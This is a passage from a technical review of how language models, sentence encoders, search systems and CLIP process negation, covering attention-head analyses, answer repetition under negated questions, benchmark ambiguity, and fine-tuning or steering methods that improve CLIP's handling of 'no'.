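| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The sensitivity figures rule out a model that ignores "not" and picks at random, even though accuracy is near 50 per cent. In copies of OLMo-2 saved during pretraining, accuracy under negation fell sharply early on and then recovered, so the model first learned to favour the wrong answer.

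The low accuracy depends partly on the choice of words, since a model may rank "dog" below "frog" but "cat" above it. In a later experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared the average scores of several right and wrong answers for each prompt, which greatly improved accuracy under negation. The figures in the table therefore show how often one specific right answer scored higher than one specific wrong answer, not the share of false sentences the models would write.

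### Shortcut attention heads

To find what was favouring "frog", Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a chosen later layer onwards, so that each token could draw information only from itself and from the first token of the input, a marker with no content of its own. The models already gave these two tokens 64 to 80 per cent of their attention at the end of a prompt, so the restriction was unlikely to break them completely.

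With this change, accuracy under negation rose in every model, from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent in Llama-3.1. Some late attention heads, which Zhou and colleagues call shortcut heads, had evidently been making words associated with the topic more likely, such as "frog" after "amphibian", regardless of "not". The researchers tried every starting layer and reported the best result on the same prompts, so the gains are somewhat overstated. But the best starting layer was past the halfway point in all six models, and affirmative accuracy had nearly reached its normal level by that layer. Even the best models chose wrongly on about a third of the negated prompts, so shortcut heads are probably only part of the explanation.

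A narrower experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 disabled attention in a few layers at a time. Disabling it around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy under negation, disabling it around layer 17 improved accuracy, and disabling it in much later layers made little difference. The attention that carries the negation to the end of the prompt therefore comes shortly before the attention that works against it.

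### Building "not Y" or suppressing Y

Zhou and colleagues describe two ways a model could get from "not a gas" to "solid". In suppression, it starts with words for all kinds of matter and lowers the scores of those for gases. In construction, it builds a vector for "not a gas" that directly raises the scores of words such as "solid".

Researchers traced how Llama-3.1 and Mistral process negation. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect this information there almost perfectly. Attention in the middle layers then passes information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

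To interpret that information, the researchers ran the output of these attention layers through the model's final scoring step to see which words it raised or lowered. For "not in Asia", the output raised "America", and for "not located near the ocean", it raised "inland". Another language model checked the ten most strongly raised and lowered words in each of nine layers. It found a raised word related to "not Y" in over 80 per cent of examples, and a lowered word related to Y in over 30 per cent.

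Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both methods but rely more on construction. Their evidence that models build something like "not Y" is good, because the middle layers that raise these words are also the ones that matter most for accuracy. The comparison of 80 and 30 per cent is weaker evidence about which method dominates, because far more words relate to "not in Asia" than to "Asia", and a single related word in any of the nine layers was enough to count. The checker could also accept loosely related words. The sample answer in its instructions counts "remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable".

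### Repeating the answer to the opposite question

Yoon and colleagues tested more recent models, including the commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They negated each question with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and measured how often a model that had answered the original question correctly changed its answer. The test is lenient because any different answer counts as a change.

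The overall figures include results on questions about images, but the table covers only the four text sets and gives the percentage of answers that changed. PopQA and RippleEdits contain questions about real facts, while PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds contain questions about invented people, to be answered using supplied documents, such as "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?"

| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds | Average |
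|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 40.8 | 14.1 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 58.1 | 31.1 | 50.4 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 68.2 | 44.8 | 70.1 | 42.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 55.4 | 52.5 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 43.3 | 13.5 | 26.8 | 32.2 | 29.0 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 56.2 | 32.0 | 65.3 | 30.5 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3 | 43.6 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 42.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3 | 51.0 | 67.0 | 34.9 | 54.8 |

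On average, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in about 58 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 45 per cent. The commercial models did no better than the largest Gemma. Within the Gemma family, though, average performance improved with size, unlike in the 2023 tests of negated facts.

Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this link varied among the six openly available models. If a model used its knowledge of the capital of Spain to decide what to exclude, greater confidence should have made it less likely to repeat "Madrid".

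The models also tended to reuse certain replacement answers. If a model usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital, it will be right for Spain but wrong for France. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 53.2 per cent of cases when its usual replacement differed from the original answer, but in 34.2 per cent when they were the same.

### How Gemma moves from "Madrid" to "Paris"

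Yoon and colleagues traced this process mainly in Gemma 3-12B, using cases in which the model did change its answer. Information about the negation first reaches the words that name the type of answer, such as "the capital of", and then the end of the prompt. There, it shifts the model's internal vector in much the same direction whatever the question is. When the researchers subtracted the average shift in the middle layers, the original answer returned in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. The shift can't specify the new answer by itself, because it is similar for questions with different answers.

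Three changes follow in the later layers. Some attention heads give less weight to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", and so retrieve "Madrid" less strongly. Others give more weight to the words that name the answer's type, which makes cities in general more likely. Some neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, make particular answers such as "Paris" more likely.

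The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. In one attention head, the weight on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent when it gave the same answer again. Doubling the effect of the negation on 256 selected neurons in the failed cases reduced the share of repeated answers from 100 to 58.6 per cent.

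These neurons may suppress answers more than they promote them. In the successful cases, doubling the effect of the negation on the neurons made the original answer thousands of times less probable, but it also made the alternative about 65 per cent less probable. The alternative became more probable relative to "Madrid" only because the probability of "Madrid" fell further.

The evidence is weaker for other models. Subtracting the average shift at layer 24 made Gemma 3-12B return to its original answer 41.8 per cent of the time, up from 4.6 per cent. The same step raised the rate from 1.1 to 11.6 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B. It had almost no effect in Llama 3.1-8B, although the shift mattered more at an earlier layer. We therefore can't assume that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, whose internal vectors the researchers did not examine, repeat answers for the same reason.

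### Do the two explanations conflict?

Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to shortcut attention heads that override a working negation process. Yoon and colleagues argue that this process is itself unreliable because it weakens the original answer without accounting for what the question excludes. The first account implies that removing the interference should fix many errors, while the second implies that the model's response to "not" needs strengthening.

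The difference comes partly from the tasks. "An animal that is not an amphibian" names the excluded category, so the model can build a vector for "not an amphibian" from words in the prompt. "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid, so the model has to retrieve it, and weakening that retrieval is an obvious way to avoid answering "Madrid". A model could therefore rely more on constructing the negated meaning in the first task and more on suppressing the excluded answer in the second.

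The two accounts also agree that "not" changes the model's internal vectors in the expected direction, and that errors occur when support for the original answer is stronger. The heads that Yoon and colleagues identified may serve some of the same functions as Zhou and colleagues' shortcut heads, but the two groups selected heads by different methods and mostly studied different models. Removing what the selected heads drew from words such as "Spain" fixed only about 5 per cent of Gemma's failures, so competing attention can't fully explain them.

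### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a natural question?

Hardly anyone would ask this question. Someone who received it in a message might assume a typo and answer "Madrid", or ask what the sender meant. Yoon and colleagues filtered out ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but told the automatic judge not to reject a question for being unusual in conversation. Their results may therefore partly measure how often models treat an odd question as a mistake.

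This objection resembles the one about "A robin is not a ___", where BERT had little relevant text to imitate, but here the concern is that an assistant's training rewards helpful guesses about what a user wants. But a guess that the user made a mistake would not explain why Gemma repeated answers more often when the original answer was also its preferred replacement. At least some of the failures therefore seem to come from how the model chooses an alternative.

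A fairer test would give the model a reason to exclude the answer. For example, a user might write that they have already visited the capital of Spain and want to see another Spanish city. If models rarely replied "Madrid", the high repetition rates would reflect the strange questions more than a general weakness. In Rana's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B often used a word it was told to avoid, which suggests that some errors would remain, at least in smaller models.

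Ambiguous wording affects another recent test even more clearly. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on short inferences. In one prompt, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The right answer is no. Other prompts use "not correct" instead of "incorrect". The researchers switched off the models' written reasoning where they could. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

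| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 91.5 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2 | 29.8 |

Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that ...?" can be a request for agreement, like "Isn't it correct that ...?" On that reading, "yes" means the statement is correct, which reverses every right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 17.5 per cent, would then score 82.5 per cent, close to its result with "incorrect". Its actual score is too far below chance for simple confusion, so it probably used this reading most of the time. This doesn't explain the results for every wording, because the 29 models together scored 56.5 per cent on "Is it not probable that ...?", which also allows both readings.

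Unambiguous negation also lowered accuracy. Across all 29 models, accuracy was 71.0 per cent when the question began "Is it true that" and 58.4 per cent when it began "Is it false that".

### Models that reason before answering

The best recent results come from a test that removes the ambiguity. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, gave models sets of rules containing "not" and told them which definition of "not" to apply. Suppose the rules are that lamp A is on if lamp B is not on, and lamp B is on if lamp A is not on. Either lamp could be the one that is on. Whether lamp A is on then depends on the definition:

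| Definition | Answer |
|---|---|
| True if it holds in at least one consistent situation | Yes |
| True if it holds in every consistent situation | No |
| Allow a third value when the rules settle nothing | Undefined |
| Treat a failed attempt to prove something as proof that it is false | The search never ends |

The researchers generated 120 longer rule sets of this kind and used software to find the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four definitions. The older o4-mini scored 98 to 100 per cent on three definitions and 81 per cent on the fourth, which allows a third value besides true and false. It recognised that the loop of rules was undefined but answered "false". Three openly available models with 8 to 32 billion weights scored between 31 and 74 per cent. They also changed their answers in more than half of the tests where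 only the order of the rules changed.

Claude Sonnet 5 had a perfect score on Bao and colleagues' test but repeated its answer in almost half of Yoon and colleagues' text cases. A model can therefore apply "not" precisely and still fail to do so when a short question seems to call for a familiar fact. This doesn't prove that written reasoning makes the difference, because Bao and colleagues also defined "not", used rules with no well-known answer to compete with the right one, and asked the model to choose among a few labels.

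Running the same model on the same questions with reasoning switched on and off would separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this test in 2023, with models from the GPT-3 period, but they also changed the examples in the prompt. For recent models, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that some can follow a stated definition of negation through long chains of rules. Any estimate of the rate of everyday negation errors based on these tests would be a guess, especially for models released after them.

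### What this suggests about BERT

BERT and RoBERTa largely failed with negated facts, but RoBERTa-large often took account of a statement that ruled something out for an invented person, Jessica. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this apparent conflict reflects competing processes within one model. That fits Kletz and colleagues' point that stored knowledge about birds may outweigh the word "cannot", whereas no stored fact competes in the items about Jessica.

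The link that Yoon and colleagues found between confidence and repetition fits this explanation. Their results on invented people complicate it, because models often repeated answers that came from the supplied documents. Claude Sonnet 5 changed only 34.9 per cent of its answers on SynthWorlds, fewer than on either set of real facts. An answer that the model has just worked out from a text may be as hard to exclude as a stored fact.

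These results cannot establish what happens in BERT. The models the researchers analysed predict each word using only the words before it, have over 30 times as many weights as BERT-base, and were trained on far more text. BERT's response to negation may also be too weak or inconsistent to compete. In the larger models, "not" shifted the preference in the right direction in at least 95 per cent of pairs, whereas BERT-large gave "fly" a higher probability after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can".

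The same kind of experiment on BERT would provide more direct evidence. A researcher could take Ettinger's robin sentences, block information from "robin" to the blank in the later layers, and check whether "tree" overtakes "bird" in the negated ones. This would be evidence of a shortcut only if BERT's preference for "bird" in the affirmative sentences stayed mostly intact. If "bird" lost its lead in both kinds of sentence, the experiment would only have removed BERT's knowledge of robins.

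## Single-vector representations: sentence embeddings and CLIP's text encoder

When BERT fills a blank or answers a question about a passage, it can use a separate vector for every token. Search engines and image-matching software often store just one vector per text, because comparing two stored vectors takes far less computing than running a network on every pair. Even if the network encodes "not" internally, the negation affects the comparison only if it shifts the final vector far enough, and in the right direction, to change which of two candidates is closer.

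### Turning a text into one vector

Developers can turn BERT's token vectors into one sentence embedding by averaging them, by taking the largest value in each position, or by keeping only the vector at the opening marker. They usually also fine-tune the encoder so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. Software then compares two texts by cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a**·**b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

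Here ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**. Suppose "The film was good" has the vector (3, 1) and "The film was bad" has the vector (3, −1), where the first number reflects the topic and the second the opinion. Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which is high for opposite statements, because they share a topic and the topic number is larger than the opinion number. Adding "not" to the second sentence should reverse the sign of its second number. If that number barely changes, "The film was not bad" stays closer to "The film was bad" than to "The film was good".

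### Does "not bad" lie near "good"?

Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann (2022), in *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases*, built SemAntoNeg to test whether encoders recognise paraphrases that use negation and antonyms. Each group has four short sentences, such as "I'm guilty", "I'm not guilty", "I'm innocent" and "I'm not innocent". The encoder passes an item if it places the input sentence closer to the one with the same meaning than to the other two. Each sentence is the input once, so 788 groups give 3,152 items. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent.

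The researchers tested 114 publicly available models without training them on the task. Five of the ten most downloaded scored below chance, and the most downloaded scored 1.9 per cent. Such a low score reflects a systematic preference for wrong answers. The right answer differs from the input in both the adjective and the presence of "not", while each wrong answer differs in only one of these. An encoder that mostly measures shared words will therefore almost always choose a sentence with the opposite meaning.

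The type of fine-tuning mattered a lot, even for the same pretrained network. The table shows the percentage accuracy of versions of RoBERTa-large and MPNet, another encoder.

| Fine-tuning | RoBERTa-large | MPNet-base |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose embeddings | 35.4 | 31.9 |
| Paraphrases | not listed | 76.1 |
| Human ratings of similarity | 82.4 | 70.2 |
| Natural language inference | 93.6 | 74.1 |

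An encoder couldn't reach 93.6 per cent by adding up word meanings. Suppose that adding "not" always shifted the sentence vector by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, and that replacing "guilty" with "innocent" caused a fixed shift of its own. The four sentences would then lie at the corners of a parallelogram, with each sentence diagonally opposite its paraphrase. The two diagonals can't both be shorter than all the sides, and the same holds if we measure angles instead of distances, so such an encoder would get at most two of the four items right. RoBERTa-large must therefore have combined "not" with the adjective and kept the result in the sentence's single vector.

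Vahtola and colleagues suggest that inference data helps because it contains more negation. It also includes many contradictory pairs about the same topic, so training separates sentences that share most of their words. The benefit is fairly specific. BERT-large trained on inference data scored 87.4 per cent on SemAntoNeg but 75.9 per cent on a standard paraphrase test, where the best systems exceed 90. SemAntoNeg covers only "not" with 209 adjectives.

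### Searching for documents that differ in a negation

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested document search with pairs of passages from CondaQA. In one pair, the first passage says that stainless steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", and the second says that it replaced nickel there too. One query asks which countries did not replace nickel, and the other asks which countries did. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, so guessing would score 25 per cent. A system that ignores the negation ranks the same passage first both times and scores zero.

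The systems use three main designs. A bi-encoder computes one vector for the query and one for each passage. A late-interaction model keeps a vector for every token, finds the passage token that best matches each query token, and adds up those matches:

score = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> **q**<sub>*i*</sub>·**d**<sub>*j*</sub>

A cross-encoder processes the query and the passage as one sequence, as BERT does in inference tasks. Two years later, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the experiment, got almost identical scores, and added newer models. The table shows some of their results.

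| Design | Model | Pairs ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | DPR | 6.5 |
| Bi-encoder | multi-qa-mpnet | 11.1 |
| Bi-encoder | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6 |
| Bi-encoder | GritLM-7B | 39.0 |
| Late interaction | ColBERTv1 | 19.8 |
| Cross-encoder | MonoT5-base | 34.9 |
| Cross-encoder | MonoT5-3B | 50.6 |
| Cross-encoder | jina-reranker-v2 | 65.2 |
| Generative model given both passages | o3-mini | 77.3 |

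Three people ranked ten of the pairs without a mistake. Most bi-encoders scored well below chance because they usually ranked the same passage first for both queries. Weller and colleagues found that these models gave the two passages nearly identical vectors. ColBERTv1 gave negation words their own vectors. However, in every example the researchers inspected, no query token's best match was a negation word, so those vectors did not contribute to the score.

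The single vector is only part of the explanation. GritLM-7B, which also uses one vector, scored well above chance. Fine-tuning on NevIR's 948 training pairs raised multi-qa-mpnet from 11.1 to 50.1 per cent, so one vector can hold much more information about negation than it does after standard training. But MonoT5-base, a cross-encoder, reached 71.3 per cent with the same training data. A cross-encoder has an advantage because it can compare the query with the relevant clause, whereas a bi-encoder computes the passage's vector before there is a query.

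The fine-tuned bi-encoder also became much worse at ordinary web search. Stopping its training at a better point reduced this decline, and the model still scored 48.9 per cent on NevIR. Its gain on NevIR did not carry over to ExcluIR, a set of queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned four models, one of each design, and only the cross-encoder improved on one test after training on the other. Some of the improvement on NevIR was therefore probably specific to that dataset.

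### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, extends the bi-encoder design to images. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. In the text encoder, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The vector at the end marker can draw on the whole caption, so it serves as the caption's embedding. The two encoders exchange no information before the final comparison of their vectors.

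Xu (2026), in *Omni-NegCLIP*, sets out the training objective. CLIP processes a batch of *B* images with their captions. For image *i*, with unit-length image vector **x**<sub>*i*</sub> and caption vectors **t**<sub>1</sub> to **t**<sub>*B*</sub>, the loss is

*L*<sub>*i*</sub> = −log [ exp(τ **x**<sub>*i*</sub>·**t**<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(τ **x**<sub>*i*</sub>·**t**<sub>*j*</sub>) ]

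The loss falls when the image scores higher with its own caption than with the others in the batch. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way. CLIP multiplies every cosine similarity by the factor τ, which it also learns.

CLIP can usually meet this objective without learning what "no" means, because the other captions in a batch usually describe quite different pictures and the nouns are enough to pick out the right one. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that a batch will rarely contain both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass".

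Negation is also rare in captions, because people mostly describe what a picture shows. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a negation in 0.70 per cent of the 414 million captions in LAION-400M, less than a tenth of the rate in Wikipedia sentences. Some of these negations don't describe anything missing from the picture. For example, one photo of ribs has a caption that includes "You will NOT fail with this technique". Many public versions of CLIP were trained on LAION-400M, but OpenAI's original was not, so the rate of negation in its training captions may differ.

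### How much can one image separate two similar captions?

Suppose a caption and its negation have the unit vectors **t**<sub>1</sub> and **t**<sub>2</sub>, and an image has the unit vector **x**. The difference between the image's two cosine similarities is **x**·**t**<sub>1</sub> − **x**·**t**<sub>2</sub> = **x**·(**t**<sub>1</sub> − **t**<sub>2</sub>). A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, and **x** has length 1, so

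|**x**·**t**<sub>1</sub> − **x**·**t**<sub>2</sub>| ≤ ‖**t**<sub>1</sub> − **t**<sub>2</sub>‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(**t**<sub>1</sub>, **t**<sub>2</sub>))

The last step follows from expanding the squared length, which gives 1 + 1 − 2**t**<sub>1</sub>·**t**<sub>2</sub>. If the captions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the two scores can differ by at most √0.04 = 0.2. At 0.9998, the limit is 0.02. If the vectors are identical, every image gets the same score with both captions.

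This limit doesn't depend on the image encoder. Even if the encoder detected perfectly that a picture contains no dog, the picture's match scores for "a dog" and "no dog" could differ only as much as the two caption vectors allow.

However, high similarity between two captions doesn't prove that CLIP will fail to distinguish them. CLIP multiplies the cosine similarity between each caption and the image by τ before softmax converts the results into probabilities. If τ is 100, a difference of 0.02 between the captions' similarities becomes 2, which gives odds of about 7 to 1. Small differences can therefore be decisive, but multiplying them can't correct a wrong ranking.

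Let **δ** be the vector for "no dog" minus the vector for "a dog". Its direction matters more than its length. CLIP scores "no dog" higher than "a dog" when the product of **δ** with the image vector, **x**·**δ**, is positive, so correct matching requires a positive product for pictures without dogs and a negative one for pictures with them. A short **δ** can meet this condition, while a long one can fail if its direction is unrelated to how the two kinds of picture differ.

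### Affirmation bias

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built NegBench, which has about 79,000 examples based on photos, videos and chest X-rays. One task adds a mention of something absent to an image's caption, such as "There is no x in the image" before the original text, and asks a model to find the image. CLIP ranked the right image in its top five for 54.8 per cent of the original COCO captions and 48.0 per cent of the altered ones.

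In the other main task, a model chooses the right caption for an image from four options. If a photo shows a dog and no cat, the right option might be "This image does not include a cat", and a wrong one "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" will favour the wrong option, because the photo shows a dog. On VOC2007, a set of everyday photos, CLIP answered 82 per cent of questions correctly when the right option was affirmative but only 3 per cent when it was negative, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

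Alhamoud and colleagues use the term affirmation bias for this tendency to treat a negated caption much like an affirmative one. The best overall score among the original CLIP-type models was 39 per cent, on COCO photos. Larger versions did no better. Two models specialised for medical images scored 15.8 and 33.2 points lower on the X-ray questions when the options included a negation.

To look for a cause, the researchers wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each of several objects and plotted their vectors using principal component analysis, which reduces the vectors to the few directions in which they vary most. In CLIP, the vectors for affirmative and negated captions overlapped. In a text-only sentence encoder, the vectors formed separate groups by object and by whether the caption was negated. In ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions from templates, the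 vectors for negated captions clustered near a single point regardless of the object mentioned.

These plots involve no images, so they are good evidence that the text encoder contributes to the problem. The text-only comparison also suggests that CLIP's training is the cause, since a single vector can keep the two kinds of caption apart. But overlap in a plot doesn't prove that the vectors lack the distinction, because the method discards directions with little variation. Clear separation doesn't guarantee good performance either, as ConCLIP shows.

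Alhamoud and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on millions of generated captions that mention absent objects. The control used the same images with their original captions. The table gives the results on COCO as percentages.

| Training | Search with negation, right image in top five | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original captions | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 57.8 | 47.3 |
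| Negated captions and multiple-choice examples | 51.9 | 54.4 |

About two-thirds of the largest improvement in search came from training on ordinary captions. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that negated captions helped, because the control lowered CLIP's score, though the highest score came partly from practice with the question format.

### Following "no" through the text encoder

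Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, tested where in CLIP information about "no" affects the model's scores. They used image and caption pairs from VALSE, a benchmark with some weaknesses, and compared captions such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP chose the right caption in about 69 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

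Their method, causal tracing, runs the text encoder on the affirmative caption but replaces the vector at one position in one layer with the corresponding vector from the negated caption. Suppose a photo of giraffes scores 25 with the affirmative caption and 22 with the negated one. If a replacement lowers the affirmative caption's score to 23, it reproduces two-thirds of the effect of "no".

Up to layer 3, replacements had an effect almost only at the position of "no". At layer 4, most of the effect moved to the last two positions, the full stop and the end marker. From layer 8 on, the effect was concentrated at the end marker, which supplies the caption's embedding. When the negated caption was the right one, the noun's position also mattered, especially in the middle layers. An attention head in layer 4 linked the full stop strongly to "no", which suggests that the information moves through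 this head.

When CLIP answers correctly, its text encoder therefore carries information about "no" into the final vector. But the experiment covers only the 153 of 490 items that CLIP got right by a clear margin. It can't show where the process fails in the other items, because those items have little or no correct effect to reproduce. The heads that attended to "no" did so equally strongly whether or not CLIP answered correctly, so failure to attend to the word doesn't explain the errors.

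In 295 of the 490 items, the two captions' scores differed by no more than 1. If CLIP's multiplying factor is 100, their cosine similarities differed by at most 0.01, so "no" often had only a weak effect on the match. The image also affected CLIP's accuracy, which reached 85 per cent on photos where the object in question filled at least a tenth of the picture.

### Retraining only the text encoder

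Park and colleagues built NegationCLIP by fine-tuning only CLIP's text encoder, on 229,000 image and caption pairs, and leaving the image encoder unchanged. For most of the captions, they used a language model to name an object that might plausibly appear in the photo, checked with a second model that it was absent, and had the language model add its absence to the caption. They made the other captions from questions about images that had been answered "no", so these also covered actions and attributes.

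They tested it on VALSE and NegRefCOCOg. In NegRefCOCOg, the model must match a description, such as "a man with a beard not riding an elephant", to one of two image regions showing the same kind of object, so guessing would score 50 per cent. For the smallest version of CLIP, accuracy rose from 71 to 80 per cent on VALSE and from 57.7 to 64.1 per cent on NegRefCOCOg.

NegationCLIP's training changed only the text encoder, so the image vectors already contained the information needed to answer the questions it newly got right. The result doesn't show where the remaining errors arise, including those on more than a third of NegRefCOCOg. The training may also have helped for reasons unrelated to negation, since it used COCO photos and the model's success at ordinary COCO searches rose from 54.8 to 68.0 per cent. Training a version on the same photos without the negations would show how much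 of the gain came from better matching in general.

The choice of negations affected the VALSE score, which was only about 74 per cent when Park and colleagues replaced the plausible absent objects with random ones.

Their experiment with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, is more direct evidence about the text encoder because it doesn't use CLIP's image encoder. They replaced the program's CLIP text encoder with NegationCLIP's and changed nothing else. The share of images that showed the requested subject and left out the negated element rose from 29.5 to 44.9 per cent. A model trained to answer questions about images scored the results, so the exact figures depend on its accuracy.

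### A negation direction

Sammani and colleagues asked whether CLIP could handle negation better without retraining. They took 4,000 COCO captions, had a language model negate each one, and collected the end-marker vector from every layer of CLIP's text encoder. At layer 4, a linear classifier separated original from negated captions with at least 99 per cent accuracy. This shows that the vectors contain information about negation, but not that CLIP uses it.

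The classifier's weights define a direction **w**, scaled to length 1, that points towards negated captions. For each negated search query, the researchers moved the vector **h** at every layer a little way in that direction:

**h**′ = (1 − α)**h** + α‖**h**‖**w**

The best value of α was 0.13, and larger values distorted the rest of the meaning. The researchers tested the method on 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, using 25,000 COCO photos. Qwen3-VL, a model that can process images, then judged whether the top result showed the right scene and lacked the excluded item. The table gives the percentage of top results that met both conditions, according to three sizes of Qwen3-VL. CLIP-CC12M is the model that Alhamoud and colleagues trained on negated captions.

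| Method | 32B judge | 8B judge | 4B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 44.9 | 46.0 | 46.9 |
| CLIP-CC12M | 53.1 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Moving along the negation direction | 54.3 | 53.7 | 54.0 |

Moving the vectors improved on the original CLIP by 7 to 9 points and roughly matched a model trained on millions of examples. The text encoder therefore has usable information about negation, but it normally has too little influence on the result. On a second test with unusual images, the number of successful queries rose from six to eight, but the test has only ten queries.

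The reason the method works is less clear. The researchers added the same direction to every query, whether the excluded item was a cashier or a dog. If they had changed only the final vector, each photo's score would have shifted by roughly the same amount for every query, perhaps favouring emptier scenes in general. Because they changed every layer, the added direction could also interact with the words in the query. Changing one layer at a time, and comparing the result with an equally large change in a random direction, would help separate these explanations.

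### What a retrieval score measures

Sammani and colleagues also criticise the usual way of scoring image searches. A benchmark normally counts only one photo as correct for each query, but many photos may show a clean kitchen with nobody in it. A model that finds another matching photo gets no credit. A retrieval score also combines two abilities, finding the right scene and leaving out the excluded item.

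In their NegBench figures from the largest judge, the top result showed the right scene for 47.2 per cent of queries with the original CLIP and 62.0 per cent with NegCLIP, a version trained to distinguish captions with reordered words. It showed the right scene without the excluded item for 40.3 per cent of queries with CLIP and 53.1 per cent with NegCLIP. About 85 per cent of CLIP's correct scenes therefore satisfied the negation, compared with about 86 per cent of NegCLIP's, so NegCLIP's large lead came almost entirely from finding the right scene more often.

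A photo of the right scene will often lack the excluded item by chance, and the test doesn't show how often. The high percentages therefore don't mean that CLIP handled most of the negations.

### Tuning early layers or adding a module

Xu's Omni-NegCLIP retrains only the first six of the text encoder's twelve layers and the final projection, because when Xu fine-tuned one layer at a time, the early layers learned negation better than the later ones. This fits with Quantmeyer and colleagues' finding that information about "no" moves to the end of the caption at layer 4. Xu's result doesn't prove that the original fault lies in the early layers, though, because changing them also affects everything the later layers compute.

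The training covers both false captions, which deny something that is in the picture, and true captions, which deny something that is absent. CC-Neg tests the false captions and NegRefCOCOg the true ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smallest version of CLIP. Alhamoud and colleagues write CoN-CLIP as ConCLIP.

| Model | CC-Neg | NegRefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.7 | 57.7 |
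| CoN-CLIP | 99.7 | 55.2 |
| NegationCLIP | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Omni-NegCLIP, first six layers | 99.6 | 64.6 |
| Omni-NegCLIP, all twelve layers | 99.5 | 63.2 |

The near-perfect CC-Neg scores are weak evidence that these models understand negation. Park and colleagues point out that the negated caption in CC-Neg is always wrong, so a model can pass by rejecting any caption with a negation. CoN-CLIP may have learned something like this, since it did worse than the original CLIP when the negated description was true. Omni-NegCLIP did well on both tests, so it can't have relied on that rule alone. On NegRefCOCOg, its advantage over NegationCLIP is tiny, and so is the benefit of tuning six layers instead of twelve. Judging by the scores, the test probably has about 440 items, so the benefit of tuning six layers would be about six items.

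Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and added a module called CLIPGlasses. One part of it uses the text encoder's early layers and final output to estimate a vector for the excluded item. Another part estimates how strongly to penalise images that match that item. When a classifier detects a negation, the score becomes

*S* = *S*<sub>caption</sub> − λ*S*<sub>excluded</sub>

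Suppose the query is "a street with no cars". A photo of a busy street scores 25 against the full query and 24 against "cars", while a photo of an empty street scores 24 and 18. CLIP ranks the busy street first by the full-query score. Subtracting λ times the "cars" score, with λ set to 0.5, gives the busy street 13 and the empty street 15, so the empty street now ranks first.

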